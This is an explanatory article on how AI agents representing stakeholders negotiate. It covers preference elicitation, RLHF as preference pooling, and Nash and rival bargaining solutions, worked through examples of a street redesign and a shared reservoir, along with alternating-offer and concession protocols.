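# Negotiation among AI agents that represent stakeholders

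## What does it mean for software agents to negotiate for stakeholders?

Many decisions affect several people who want different things. One way to make such a decision is to give each person or group a software agent that states what they want and bargains with the other agents. The result may be a price between a buyer and a seller, or a rule that a whole neighbourhood must follow.

Suppose a city lets an AI system set the traffic signals on a shared street and decide who may use the kerb lane at which hours. *DeCoR* (Poudel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this, a system trained to place crosswalks and time the signals on a real 750-metre corridor. It cut waiting by 79% for pedestrians and 65% for vehicles compared with fixed-time signals. Its designers chose the goal of minimising the joint delay to pedestrians and vehicles. That goal is sensible, but it doesn't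 account for a shopkeeper who needs a van at the door at eight in the morning, or a resident woken by engines at night.

Residents, shopkeepers and cyclists are all *stakeholders* in the street, people or groups the decision affects, whether or not anyone speaks for them. A stakeholder with an agent is that agent's *principal*, and the software is a *representative agent*. Its *mandate* is the authority its principal has given it, including the limits on that authority. For example, the shopkeepers might let their agent trade away evening deliveries but never morning ones. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed standard for coordinating agents that answer to different principals, explains that a single principal can settle any conflict by decree, whereas independent principals have to agree with each other, or at least agree on an arbiter or a policy for arbitration.

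Here are some invented figures for three proposals about the street.

| Proposal | Shopkeepers | Cyclists | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading in the kerb lane before 10 a.m. | +8 | −3 | −1 |
| Green lights timed to cycling speed | −2 | +6 | −1 |
| Signals that slow traffic at night | −1 | −2 | +7 |
| All three together | +5 | +1 | +5 |

Each figure is a *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is for one party on that party's own scale. Zero is the value of the street as it is now. The street stays that way if the talks fail, so zero is also the *disagreement point*, what each party gets without an agreement. Each proposal alone helps one group and hurts two. Only all three together leave every group better off than today. This package is also *Pareto optimal*, meaning that any other combination that is better for one group is worse for another. Since each group has its own scale,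 we can't tell from the table whether the shopkeepers' 5 is as large a gain as the residents' 5. A system that adds up the figures must give each group a *weight*, its share of influence in the joint decision, and what would make such a bargain fair is a question for bargaining theory.

Research on agents like these is much older than language models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces it to a classification of negotiation problems by Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994), work on deadlines by Kraus, Wilkenfeld and Zlotkin (1995), and formulas by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998) that set an agent's next offer from its deadline and the other side's behaviour. Mols reported in *Communications of the ACM* that an annual contest for such programs began in 2010. These agents exchanged structured offers, not ordinary language. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade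 with Private Information* (2026), systems that learned to bargain in dialogue arrived in 2017, and in 2022 a language model joined to a planning module played Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, at a human level. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people wrote instructions for language-model agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart uses such agents for minor contracts with thousands of suppliers.

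### From a person's wishes to a decision

Negotiating for stakeholders through software agents has five stages, and something can be lost at each: eliciting the stakeholders' preferences, encoding them in an agent, exchanging offers, settling on a decision and revising it later.

*Preference elicitation* means finding out what a principal wants by asking or observing them. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues note in *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* that people tire of questions, often struggle to state their preferences, and may reverse them when the same outcome is presented as a loss instead of a gain. Open conversation can bring out more than a form does. In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), people who discussed a street redesign with language-model agents worried that new trees would not take root and asked who would collect the leaves. Elicitation misses whatever nobody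 asks about and the principal does not think to mention. An agent for a whole group also leaves out the disagreements within it. For example, "the residents" in the table presumably include some who drive home late and would hate the night signals.

Someone then has to put the answers in a form the agent can use, which was a table of scores for older agents and is usually text for language-model agents. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues) proposes a travel recommender with separate agents for travellers, businesses and third parties such as local communities, and writes each one's objective into the agent's standing instructions. The risk is that the agent relies on the *model prior*, what a language model assumes about a person before being told anything. This would reduce *fidelity*, how closely an agent's conduct or its result matches what the principal would have done or obtained.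 *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where agents interview their users, keep notes and deliberate in their absence. It measures how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where texts with the same meaning score close to 1. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, against 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but in one deliberation 36 of 54 opinions written from notes opened with the same phrase.

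The agents next exchange offers under a *protocol*, the rules that set who may make which offer, when, and how the negotiation ends. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) explains that in the protocols that dominate the older research, an agent can only accept, make a counter-offer or walk away. *Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) describes bargaining as a search through a space of possible agreements, with one dimension for each issue. This space grows quickly. In a test game from *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026), six parties, including a company, a mayor, a union and an environmental league, negotiate only five issues, but the options combine into 720 possible deals. A refusal without a reason gives the proposer no hint about which deal to try next, so Jennings and colleagues add critiques (the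 price is fine but the delivery is too late) and arguments meant to change the other side's view. Free conversation also lets agents explain their offers, but quieter parties can lose their influence because language-model agents tend to favour whoever speaks first or argues most fluently, a problem that Forster and colleagues cite from earlier studies.

A decision can become final when every party whose consent the protocol requires has accepted it. In the test game, the company and a federal department each hold a veto. The alternative is a *social choice rule*, a method that turns the preferences of several parties into one collective decision. Agents on Habermolt write candidate statements and rank them, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner from those rankings. This process loses detail. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, with two language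 models as judges. Habermolt's own method ranked as the most representative, but the judges gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but fewer agents would recognise its statement as their own.

The last step is revision, which people rarely do. Of 91 users whose Habermolt agents had submitted an opinion, 8 ever changed one. Correcting an agent's notes affects only what it does afterwards, so earlier misstatements remain in the deliberations where the agent made them.

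### Three meanings of "updating preferences"

People use this phrase for three different things, and each calls for a different response.

The parties may change the weights. Suppose they have told the AI system to pick the combination of proposals with the highest weighted sum of utilities. With equal weights, it picks all three proposals. If the shopkeepers and residents keep a weight of 1 and the cyclists have a weight of *w*, the cycling-speed green lights add 6*w* − 2 − 1 to the total. This is negative when *w* is below one half, so the system drops the lights, even though the cyclists want them as much as before.

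An agent may instead learn more about a preference that has not changed. For example, the residents' 7 for calmer nights may have come from a short questionnaire answered mostly by people on the noisiest corner, and a proper survey may put it at 1. The full package would then leave the residents at −1, worse off than with no deal, and their agent should not have accepted it.

Or the residents may really come to want something else. Suppose they install better windows and, a year later, value calmer nights at 1. In that case the agent was right to accept, and the residents now have a reason to renegotiate. Baarslag and colleagues warn that an agent that relies on old answers for months will end up pursuing goals its user no longer has. Jennings and colleagues (2001) allowed that preferences can also change during the talks, because circumstances change or another party is persuasive. In *The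 Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) go further and object to treating preferences as fixed inputs, because they regard them as partly a product of the interaction.

When a figure changes from 7 to 1, the change may correct an old error or reflect a new wish. Habermolt cannot tell which has happened when a user edits an opinion, so Low and colleagues suggest asking whether the agent got it wrong or the user has changed their mind. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a third case that is easily confused with these two, in which an agent adapts to an opponent's repeated tactics without anyone's values necessarily changing.

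### Pooled ratings and single votes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting a language model to what people want, involves no bargaining. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* so that the probability of a rater preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers while keeping it close to the original model.

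The reward model gives each answer one score for everybody, so the method treats disagreement among raters as noise around a shared judgement. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, given unlimited data and complete freedom in setting the scores, the model ranks answers by their Borda score, the rate at which an answer beats a randomly drawn rival. This favours answers most people can accept over answers that some love and others hate, but it can also overrule a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red collects 7 pairwise wins and blue 6, so training favours red even though three of the five people rank blue first.

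In the street example, pooling works fairly well when each group supplies the same number of raters. The raters compare all eight combinations of the proposals, including none of them, and a combination scores one point for each rival it beats in a group's ranking and half a point for each tie. The full package wins narrowly, with 12 points against 11.5 for the runners-up. But if the residents supply twice as many raters as each other group, the night signals alone win. That result leaves shopkeepers and cyclists worse off than they are today, and pooling has no disagreement point to protect them.

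It also discards information. For 79% of the prompts in the data behind *Hidden Consensus* (2026), choosing one winning answer discards at least one other that met the same majority threshold. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say that the reward model fits a "mythical" user, and they measure how badly real users can fare by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. Their bounds depend on β, which measures how reliably people pick the option they like better. When β is large and each person gives a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. For RLHF the distortion is at least about β, and it can be exponentially worse when training also keeps the model near its starting point. Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. *RLHF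 May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that some ratings express no underlying preference. This problem also affects representative agents, since an interview can produce an opinion its subject never had.

The other alternative is a single vote. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025), language-model agents represented communities in Chicago and Houston and voted on transit policy. The ballot listed 27 policies, one for each combination of a low, medium or high fare, sales tax and driver fee. Agents either ranked up to five policies or marked the ones they approved of. Voting this way takes little computation and is easy to check, and an agent's persuasiveness doesn't affect the result. But a ranking doesn't show how much a community cares, and agents can't add policies to the ballot.

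Both limits apply to the street example. A separate vote on each proposal rejects all three by two groups to one, because the shopkeepers' 8 counts no more than the residents' −1. Voting on whole packages doesn't get the full package adopted either, because shopkeepers and cyclists would both rather drop the night signals, and every other pair of groups has the same reason to drop the third group's proposal. If a deal needs everyone's consent, the group that would lose out can refuse, which leaves the full package as the only improvement.

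Negotiation can reflect how strongly each party wants something, through what it will give up to get it. Parties can also trade one issue against another. Baarslag and colleagues describe trades over time, such as a self-driving car giving way at a junction now in return for priority later. Parties can also introduce options that nobody had listed. In an example from Jennings and colleagues, a car salesman adds a year's insurance to close a deal.

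Negotiation also has drawbacks. A party that can refuse can also hold out for more, and an agent can exaggerate how much its principal cares. Free bargaining is not in general *incentive compatible*, meaning that a party can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences. (Some auctions are incentive compatible, because the best strategy is to bid up to one's true limit.) Running several language-model agents through rounds of discussion is also slow and expensive, and they sometimes converge on a wrong answer. For reasons like these, Forster and colleagues would have each agent submit a ranked list and leave the rest mainly to a voting rule. They also cite a comparison by Uchoa and colleagues, in which mediation by a language model could favour marginalized groups, while voting tended to raise overall utility, though the comparison covered only one voting rule.

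## What counts as a fair bargain, and how do agents reach one?

Bargaining theory has several exact definitions of a good deal, and they conflict. All of them start from the *bargaining problem*, which *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) defines as a pair (*S*, *d*). *S* is the set of all combinations of utilities that the parties can reach by agreeing, and *d* is the disagreement point. A deal in *S* needs everyone's consent, whereas any party can bring about *d* alone by refusing. The parties may toss a coin between two deals, which gives each party the average of its utilities from the two, so *S* is convex, with no gaps or dents.

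Suppose two towns want to build a reservoir together. If the talks fail, they build nothing and both get a utility of 0. Party 1 is a farm town that values every litre equally, so its utility *u*₁ is its percentage of the water. Party 2 is a port that needs its first litres for drinking and values later ones less. For each value of *u*₁, the port's highest possible utility is *u*₂ = 100 − *u*₁²/100. Giving the farm town its first 10% of the water lowers the port's utility by only 1 point, but raising the farm town's share from 90% to 100% lowers it by 19. The points on this curve, the *frontier*, are the Pareto optimal deals, and the towns have to decide which of them to choose.

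### Nash's solution

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) defines the solution as the deal with the highest product of gains over the disagreement point, (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂), among deals that leave neither party worse off than *d*. With *d* at (0, 0), the product along the frontier is *u*₁(100 − *u*₁²/100). It peaks where 100 − 3*u*₁²/100 = 0, at about (57.7, 66.7). At that point, a small move along the frontier that raises one town's gain by 1% lowers the other's by 1%. Anywhere else on the frontier, some small move would raise one town's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's.

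Nash derived the product from four requirements, or axioms:

- The deal is Pareto optimal.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility (symmetry).
- Changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility scale doesn't change the deal (scale invariance).
- If the parties would choose a deal from a large set, and some of the other deals then drop out, they still choose it (contraction independence).

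The proof starts by choosing units so that *d* is (0, 0) and the deal with the highest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can lie above the line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 2, because some mixture of that point with (1, 1) would then have a product above 1. *S* therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric problem whose frontier is this line. Symmetry and Pareto optimality make (1, 1) the solution to the larger problem. Removing the extra deals leaves (1, 1) available, so by contraction independence it is also the solution to the original problem.

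In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap possessions without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, a gain of 12 for Bill and 5 for Jack. The two scales are arbitrary, so these figures don't show that Bill gained more than Jack. If the figures were sums of money and the two could pay each other, they would instead pick the swap with the largest total gain, 18, and a side payment would leave each with a gain of 9. Money gives both sides a common unit, at least for small sums, which is one reason haggling over a price is simpler than bargaining over a street.

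For three or more parties, the rule multiplies all the gains. In the street example, the full package gives the shopkeepers 5, the cyclists 1 and the residents 5, a product of 25. Suppose the groups can also agree to apply a measure on only some days, and that its effects shrink in proportion. The highest product is then about 28.7, with green lights for cyclists every day, loading on about 85% of mornings and the night signals on about 93% of nights. The shopkeepers' gain falls by 23% to about 3.8, the residents' gain falls by 7% to about 4.6, and the cyclists' gain rises by 61% to about 1.6.

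Without the symmetry axiom, the parties can have different weights. The weights enter as exponents, so the rule maximises (*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p* × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^(1 − *p*). Setting *p* = 2/3 gives the farm town twice the port's weight and moves the reservoir deal to (70.7, 50).

### Three rival solutions

Most of the argument about Nash's axioms concerns contraction independence. Suppose the farm town's pipe can carry only 60% of the water. Nash's deal stays at (57.7, 66.7), because the pipe can still carry the town's share. But the most the town could get has dropped from 100 to 60, which arguably weakens its claim.

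Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, built a solution that does respond to such a change. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the most that each party could get without leaving the other below its disagreement value. Their solution is the point on the frontier where both parties get the same fraction of their greatest possible gain:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)/(*a*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂)/(*a*₂ − *d*₂)

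Without the pipe limit, each town could get at most 100, so the solution is where *u*₁ = *u*₂, at about (61.8, 61.8). With the limit, the solution moves to (46.8, 78.1).

Kalai and Smorodinsky keep Nash's other axioms but replace contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which says that a party must not lose when the set of possible deals grows and the other party's best possible result stays the same. Nash's solution violates this axiom. Suppose engineers find a new scheme that gives the farms the whole reservoir and the port a recycling plant, worth 100 to the farms and 60 to the port. Every earlier deal is still possible, and each town's best possible result is still 100. Yet Nash's solution selects the new scheme, and the port falls from 66.7 to 60. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both towns rise to 72.4 through a lottery or a mixture of schemes.

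The egalitarian solution, from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), gives both parties the largest possible equal gain over the disagreement point. For the reservoir it is also (61.8, 61.8), but only because both towns' best result is 100. The solution has the strongest monotonicity property, that no party ever loses when the set of possible deals grows. But it can be wasteful. With the pipe limit, it gives (60, 60), although the port could have 64 without reducing the farms' share. About 3% of the water stays unused because giving it to the port would make the gains unequal.

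The utilitarian solution maximises *u*₁ + *u*₂. Here that gives (50, 75), which happens to divide the water in half. The sum does not depend on the disagreement point, so a party can end up worse off than it would be with no deal unless the rule excludes such outcomes.

The main argument for adding utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It assumes that each person and the group as a whole have consistent preferences over lotteries, so that a lottery's utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. It also assumes that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. This is because the second assumption makes the group's utility depend only on the members' utilities. Under the first, a lottery between two options must give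 both the group and each member the weighted average of the two options' utilities, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does this for every lottery.

Maximising the product of the two towns' utilities breaks Harsanyi's assumptions, because it can rank a coin toss above both of its possible results. Giving the whole reservoir to one town is worth (100, 0) or (0, 100), and the product is 0 either way. Tossing a fair coin to decide which town gets it has an expected worth of (50, 50), with a product of 2,500, so someone who maximises the product prefers the toss. With equal weights, the sum is 100 in all three cases, so a utilitarian would be just as happy to give the reservoir to one town without tossing. Many people would call the toss fairer, and for them this is a reason to doubt that a group's preferences should obey the same rules as a person's.

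The theorem also doesn't say what the weights should be, which matters a great deal once the figures come from different people.

### Changing the fallback and the units

Here are the four solutions for the reservoir, followed by two variations. In one, the port has wells that give it 40 without an agreement. In the other, the port's agent reports its utility on a scale twice as long. The last column shows the results converted back to the original scale.

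| Solution | Original problem | Port's disagreement value is 40 | Port's units doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (57.7, 66.7) | (44.7, 80.0) | (57.7, 66.7) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (61.8, 61.8) | (47.9, 77.1) | (61.8, 61.8) |
| Egalitarian | (61.8, 61.8) | (42.2, 82.2) | (78.1, 39.0) |
| Utilitarian | (50.0, 75.0) | (50.0, 75.0) | (25.0, 93.8) |

The wells help the port under every solution except the utilitarian one. Under the Nash solution, the farm town's share of the water falls from 58% to 45%. A defender of this result would say that a deal should divide only what cooperation adds, and the port could already manage 40 alone. But the result is odd, since the port needs the reservoir less than the farm town does and gets more of it.

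Doubling the port's scores doesn't change what the port wants. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky deals stay the same, because both depend only on proportions within each party's own scale. The egalitarian solution gives the port less water, because the port now appears to gain twice as much from every litre and so needs less to draw level. The utilitarian solution gives it more, because each litre sent to the port appears to do twice as much good. This has the same effect as doubling the port's weight in Harsanyi's sum. To use either the egalitarian or the utilitarian solution, someone has to decide whether 10 points for the port are worth as much as 10 points for the farm town.

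Avoiding this comparison is an advantage when nobody can make it credibly, but a drawback when people can. If one party stands to lose its home and the other a parking space, most of us would want that difference to count, but a scale-invariant rule cannot take it into account. A common compromise is to rescale each party's utilities to run from 0 to 100 before adding them. As Rachmilevitch notes, Cao showed in 1982 that Nash's solution lies between this normalised sum and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the reservoir example, the normalised sum gives 50, Nash's solution 57.7 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution 61.8.

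Nash's solution also favours parties that are less afraid of risk. In Kıbrıs's example, a country negotiating to join the European Union bargains with it over the tariff *t* that the country will charge on European imports. If both sides' utilities are linear in the tariff, they settle on 1/2. If the country becomes more cautious, so that its utility is √*t*, the tariff drops to 1/3, or to 0.38 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Similarly, Nash's solution would give the port half the water if it valued every litre equally, as the farms do. The port gets only 42% because its first litres matter most, which makes it keener to avoid ending up with nothing. Favouring parties that fear risk less is a strange principle for sharing water, though it may be a realistic prediction of how they would bargain.

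All four solutions also ignore what a negotiation is about, so any two negotiations with the same *S* and *d* get the same answer. If the farm town had polluted the port's old water supply, for example, that would make no difference unless it changed the utilities. Nash wanted to determine what two "highly rational" people of equal bargaining skill, each fully informed about the other's preferences, should expect to get, not what would be just. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, consider their theory of little relevance to questions such as "What is a just agreement?" The axioms can support a moral case for Nash's solution, but someone has to make that case. For a system that decides on behalf of stakeholders, I would treat Nash's solution as a sensible default when the stakeholders' utility scales aren't comparable, but not as a definition of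 fairness.

### Alternating offers

The solutions above define which deal agents should reach, but agents also need a procedure for reaching it. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) describes two parties who take turns proposing how to divide a sum of 1. The other party accepts, or refuses and makes the next proposal. There is no last round, but a share received one round later is worth only a fraction δ of the same share now. A higher δ means more patience.

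Suppose both parties have a discount factor δ of 0.9, and let *x* be the share a proposer can keep. A party that refuses an offer proposes in the next round and keeps *x*, which is worth 0.9*x* today. The current proposer therefore has to offer 0.9*x* and keeps *x* = 1 − 0.9*x*, or about 0.526. The other party gets 0.474 and accepts at once, since it would gain nothing by waiting. In general, the first proposer keeps (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ is the other party's. If δ₁ is 0.9 and δ₂ is 0.8, the first proposer keeps 0.714. If the less patient party goes first, it keeps only 0.357.

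Part of this comes from going first, an advantage that disappears as the rounds get shorter. With very short rounds, equally patient parties split the sum in half, and in the unequal case the more patient party gets about 0.679 no matter who goes first.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed how this procedure leads to Nash's solution. In one of their two versions, the parties don't mind waiting, but each refusal might end the talks. Suppose that risk is 10% for the two towns. The farm town then proposes (60.7, 63.1), and the port proposes (54.7, 70.1) on its turn. The port accepts 63.1 because refusing would give it a 90% chance of 70.1, which is worth about the same. The farm town likewise accepts 54.7, which is about 90% of 60.7.

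The two proposals have the same product of gains, about 3,833, because the port's utility is 10% lower in one and the farm town's is 10% lower in the other. When the risk of collapse falls to 1%, the proposals move to (58.0, 66.3) and (57.4, 67.0). Their products stay equal as they approach each other from opposite sides of the peak, so they can only meet at the peak, which is Nash's solution. If the parties agree to avoid delay rather than collapse, the more patient party's gain has a larger exponent in the product.

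The result depends on details of the protocol, some of which matter for software. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein point out that if a dollar can be divided only into whole cents and both parties have a δ above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Fast agents haggling in fixed price steps could be in that position. Rubinstein's formula also changes if each round costs a fixed amount instead of a fraction. The first proposer then takes everything if its cost is even slightly lower than the other party's, but gets only the amount of the other party's cost if its own is higher.

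With three parties, the model no longer predicts a single division. In an example by Shaked that Binmore and his co-authors describe, any division can be an equilibrium if the discount factor δ is at least one half, because a party that deviates can expect the others to punish it. If the parties ignore past offers, their shares are in the proportions 1 : δ : δ², which gives 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 when δ is 0.9.

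Other protocols lead to other solutions. In one that Moulin designed in 1984, the towns begin by bidding probabilities, and the higher bidder makes the first proposal. The other town can refuse and make a counter-proposal. If the first town accepts the counter-proposal, it takes effect with the probability that the first town bid; otherwise there is no deal. A high bid thus helps a town move first but strengthens the other side's counter-proposal. For the reservoir, both towns bid 0.618, and the result is the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal. Choosing a protocol can therefore mean choosing a standard of fairness, even if its designers never discuss one.

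### Concessions

People often negotiate by opening with a high demand and coming down step by step. According to Endriss's *Bilateral Negotiation* (2006), Rosenschein and Zlotkin named the formal version the *monotonic concession protocol* in 1994. Both agents propose a deal at the same time. In each later round, an agent either repeats its proposal or makes a new one that is better for the other side. They reach agreement when one agent's proposal is at least as good for the other agent as that agent's own proposal. If neither concedes in a round, the talks fail.

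The protocol doesn't say who should concede. A rule that the economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930 does, by comparing how much risk of failure each side can bear. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, writes it as

*Z* = (utility of own proposal − utility of the other's proposal) / utility of own proposal,

with the disagreement point at zero. *Z* is the highest probability of failure at which an agent would still rather insist than give in. The agent with the lower *Z* has more to lose from a breakdown and concedes, by enough that the other will have to concede next.

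Suppose the farm town proposes (80, 36) and the port proposes (30, 91). The farm town's *Z* is (80 − 30)/80 = 0.625, and the port's is (91 − 36)/91 = 0.604. The port concedes because its *Z* is slightly lower. Offering (33, 89.1) is enough, because it lowers the farm town's *Z* to 0.588 and the port's only to 0.596. The farm town must then concede, and might offer (79, 37.6).

This process also moves the agents towards Nash's solution. By simple algebra, the agent with the lower *Z* is always the one whose proposal has the lower product of utilities. The farm town's opening proposal has a product of 2,880 and the port's has 2,730. The port's concession raises its product to 2,941, and the farm town's reply raises its own to 2,970. Each concession raises the conceding agent's product above the other's, until the agents reach the deal with the highest product. Harsanyi (1956) made this connection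 between Zeuthen's rule and Nash's theory in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*.

Endriss notes that under this rule, when both agents have the same *Z* just before the end, one of them can gain by refusing to move, and the known remedy sometimes leads to a breakdown. Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, find the rule's logic puzzling because each party assumes the other will either accept or quit, even though the rule has both of them making further concessions. In their extended model, parties also have expectations about where the talks will end. The process still leads to Nash's solution if the parties are equally confident, but it leads to the weighted version at (70.7, 50) if the farm town is twice as confident as the port. A party can therefore get a better deal by being more confident,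 even if it has no better claim to one. They also warn that when utilities don't have the smooth, flattening shape of the port's, agents that look only at small concessions can get stuck before they reach the highest product.

If the agents know each other's utilities, they can reach a deal without a series of concessions. In Rosenschein and Zlotkin's one-step protocol, each agent submits one proposal, and the proposal with the highest product of the agents' utilities wins. An agent's best strategy is to propose a deal that maximizes this product, choosing its favorite if there are several. This protocol works for any number of agents. In protocols that rely on concessions, it is unclear what counts as a concession when there are more than two agents, and Endriss compares seven definitions. If a concession only has to improve the offer for one other agent, an agent can alternate forever between,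 for example, a proposal that suits cyclists and one that suits residents. If it has to improve the offer for every other agent, the talks are guaranteed to end, but an agent may be unable to find a concession to make.

### A single text for many linked issues

A street plan may have dozens of issues that affect each other. Thirty yes-or-no choices allow more than a billion plans, too many for agents to score and compare. One alternative is *mediated single-text negotiation*, which American mediators used at the Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel in 1978. A mediator writes one draft, asks everyone what is wrong with it, then revises it and asks again, so the parties don't exchange rival proposals. In a software version, the mediator can propose a change to the draft and keep it if no agent objects. Each agent only has to say whether it prefers the new version, so it never has to reveal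 its utilities.

A mediator who tests one change at a time can get stuck when issues are linked. Suppose the draft is worth 4 to the shopkeepers and 4 to the residents, or (4, 4). Moving the loading bay to a side street would make it worth (2, 5), because the shopkeepers would have to carry their goods further. Widening the pavement where the bay stands would make it worth (1, 3), because vans would then block the road. Doing both would make it worth (6, 7), but at least one side would refuse each change on its own, so the mediator would stop at (4, 4). Proposing changes in bundles can help, and so can letting agents accept a temporary loss in the hope of a later gain. But an agent that never accepts temporary losses can easily exploit one that does.

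The procedure does not favour Nash's solution or any of the others. If the first draft for the reservoir is worth (40, 40) and the mediator starts with changes that help the port, the talks end at (40, 84). If the mediator starts with changes that help the farms, they end at (77.5, 40). Both results are Pareto optimal, and both towns agreed to every step. The mediator's order of proposals therefore needs as much scrutiny as a voting rule would. One safeguard is to run the process several times from different drafts and let the agents choose among the results, for example by taking the one with the largest product of gains, if they are willing to report their gains.

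### Does bargaining reward those who can walk away?

The port's wells raised its utility under Nash's solution from 66.7 to 80, at the farm town's expense. In the same way, a large landlord who can wait a year for a new tenant has an advantage over a family that needs a home this month, and a theory that begins with the disagreement point seems to build that advantage into its idea of a fair deal. (It also tempts agents to exaggerate their alternatives.)

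Some alternatives should count for less than this suggests. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein distinguish what a party gets while the talks are stalled from what it gets by leaving them for good. In their model of alternating offers, an option to leave has no effect unless it is worth more than the party would get from the bargain anyway, because otherwise the threat to leave is not credible. Suppose the port has no wells but could abandon the talks and join another water scheme worth 40. It would still get 66.7 from the reservoir, the same as without that option. It would need an outside scheme worth 80 to do as well as it does with wells worth 40 that it can use during the talks. By the same reasoning, the disagreement point in a strike is what workers and employer live on while it lasts, not what the workers could earn in other jobs. This result depends on the protocol, though. If a party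 can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, it can present that offer as final, and in some equilibria the other side believes the threat.

Another reply is to guarantee each party a minimum. The effect depends on whether the guarantee covers only the deal or also a failure to agree. In the example where the port has wells, Nash's solution gives the farm town 44.7. Requiring any deal to give the farm town at least 30 changes nothing, while requiring at least 50 moves the deal to (50, 75). But if the government promises the farm town emergency water worth 30 whenever the talks fail, the disagreement point becomes (30, 40), and the deal moves to (55.8, 68.8). The farm town gains 11 points from this promise, and the government doesn't have to supply the water if the towns agree.

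The system's designer can also set the disagreement point directly and calculate the deal as if neither town had any alternative. This again gives the farm town 57.7 and the port 66.7. The port would still accept, since its wells are worth only 40. If they were worth 70, it would refuse a deal worth 66.7, and the designer would have to either compel it to accept or offer it 70, which would leave the farm town with 54.8. A chosen disagreement point therefore works without compulsion only if every party prefers the deal to its real alternative.

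Deciding in advance what happens if talks fail also removes a contest over threats. In Nash's later model, from 1953, each party first commits itself to what it will do without an agreement, and picks the threat that will most improve its eventual deal. If the city has already decided what will happen to the street, the groups have nothing to threaten with. The city's decision still favours somebody, because keeping today's layout as the default suits those who already like it. If failed talks instead closed the kerb lane to all vehicles, the shopkeepers' agent would accept much worse terms to avoid that.

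## How should each party's influence change over time?

A bargain like the one over the reservoir happens once, but a system that serves several parties may make decisions for years, and the weights they agreed on at the start may stop seeming right. One town may forecast droughts far better than the other, or one may lose every dispute. Researchers have proposed some rules that give more weight to parties that predict events well, and others that give more weight to parties that have been losing. These rules have different aims and can push the same party's influence in opposite directions.

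### Weights that follow predictions

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who jointly own a machine, such as a couple with a household robot or two countries with a powerful AI system. Before they switch it on, they choose its *policy*, a complete plan for what to do after every possible series of observations. The parties have different goals and different beliefs about what will happen. Each knows what the other believes, and neither wants to change its mind. Critch works out which policies are Pareto optimal when each party judges them by its own beliefs.

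Harsanyi's theorem, which recommends a fixed weighted sum of utilities, assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch proves that without this agreement the weights have to move. Each time the machine observes something, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party had given to that observation. In symbols, let *h* be everything the machine has observed and done so far, and let P₁(*h*) and P₂(*h*) be the probabilities that the parties gave at the outset to those observations, given the machine's actions. The machine then takes the action *a* with the highest value of

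*w*₁ P₁(*h*) E₁[*U*₁ | *h*, *a*] + *w*₂ P₂(*h*) E₂[*U*₂ | *h*, *a*],

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights and E₁[*U*₁ | *h*, *a*] is the utility party 1 would expect from the action. The machine uses party 1's beliefs to judge what is good for party 1, and party 2's beliefs to judge what is good for party 2.

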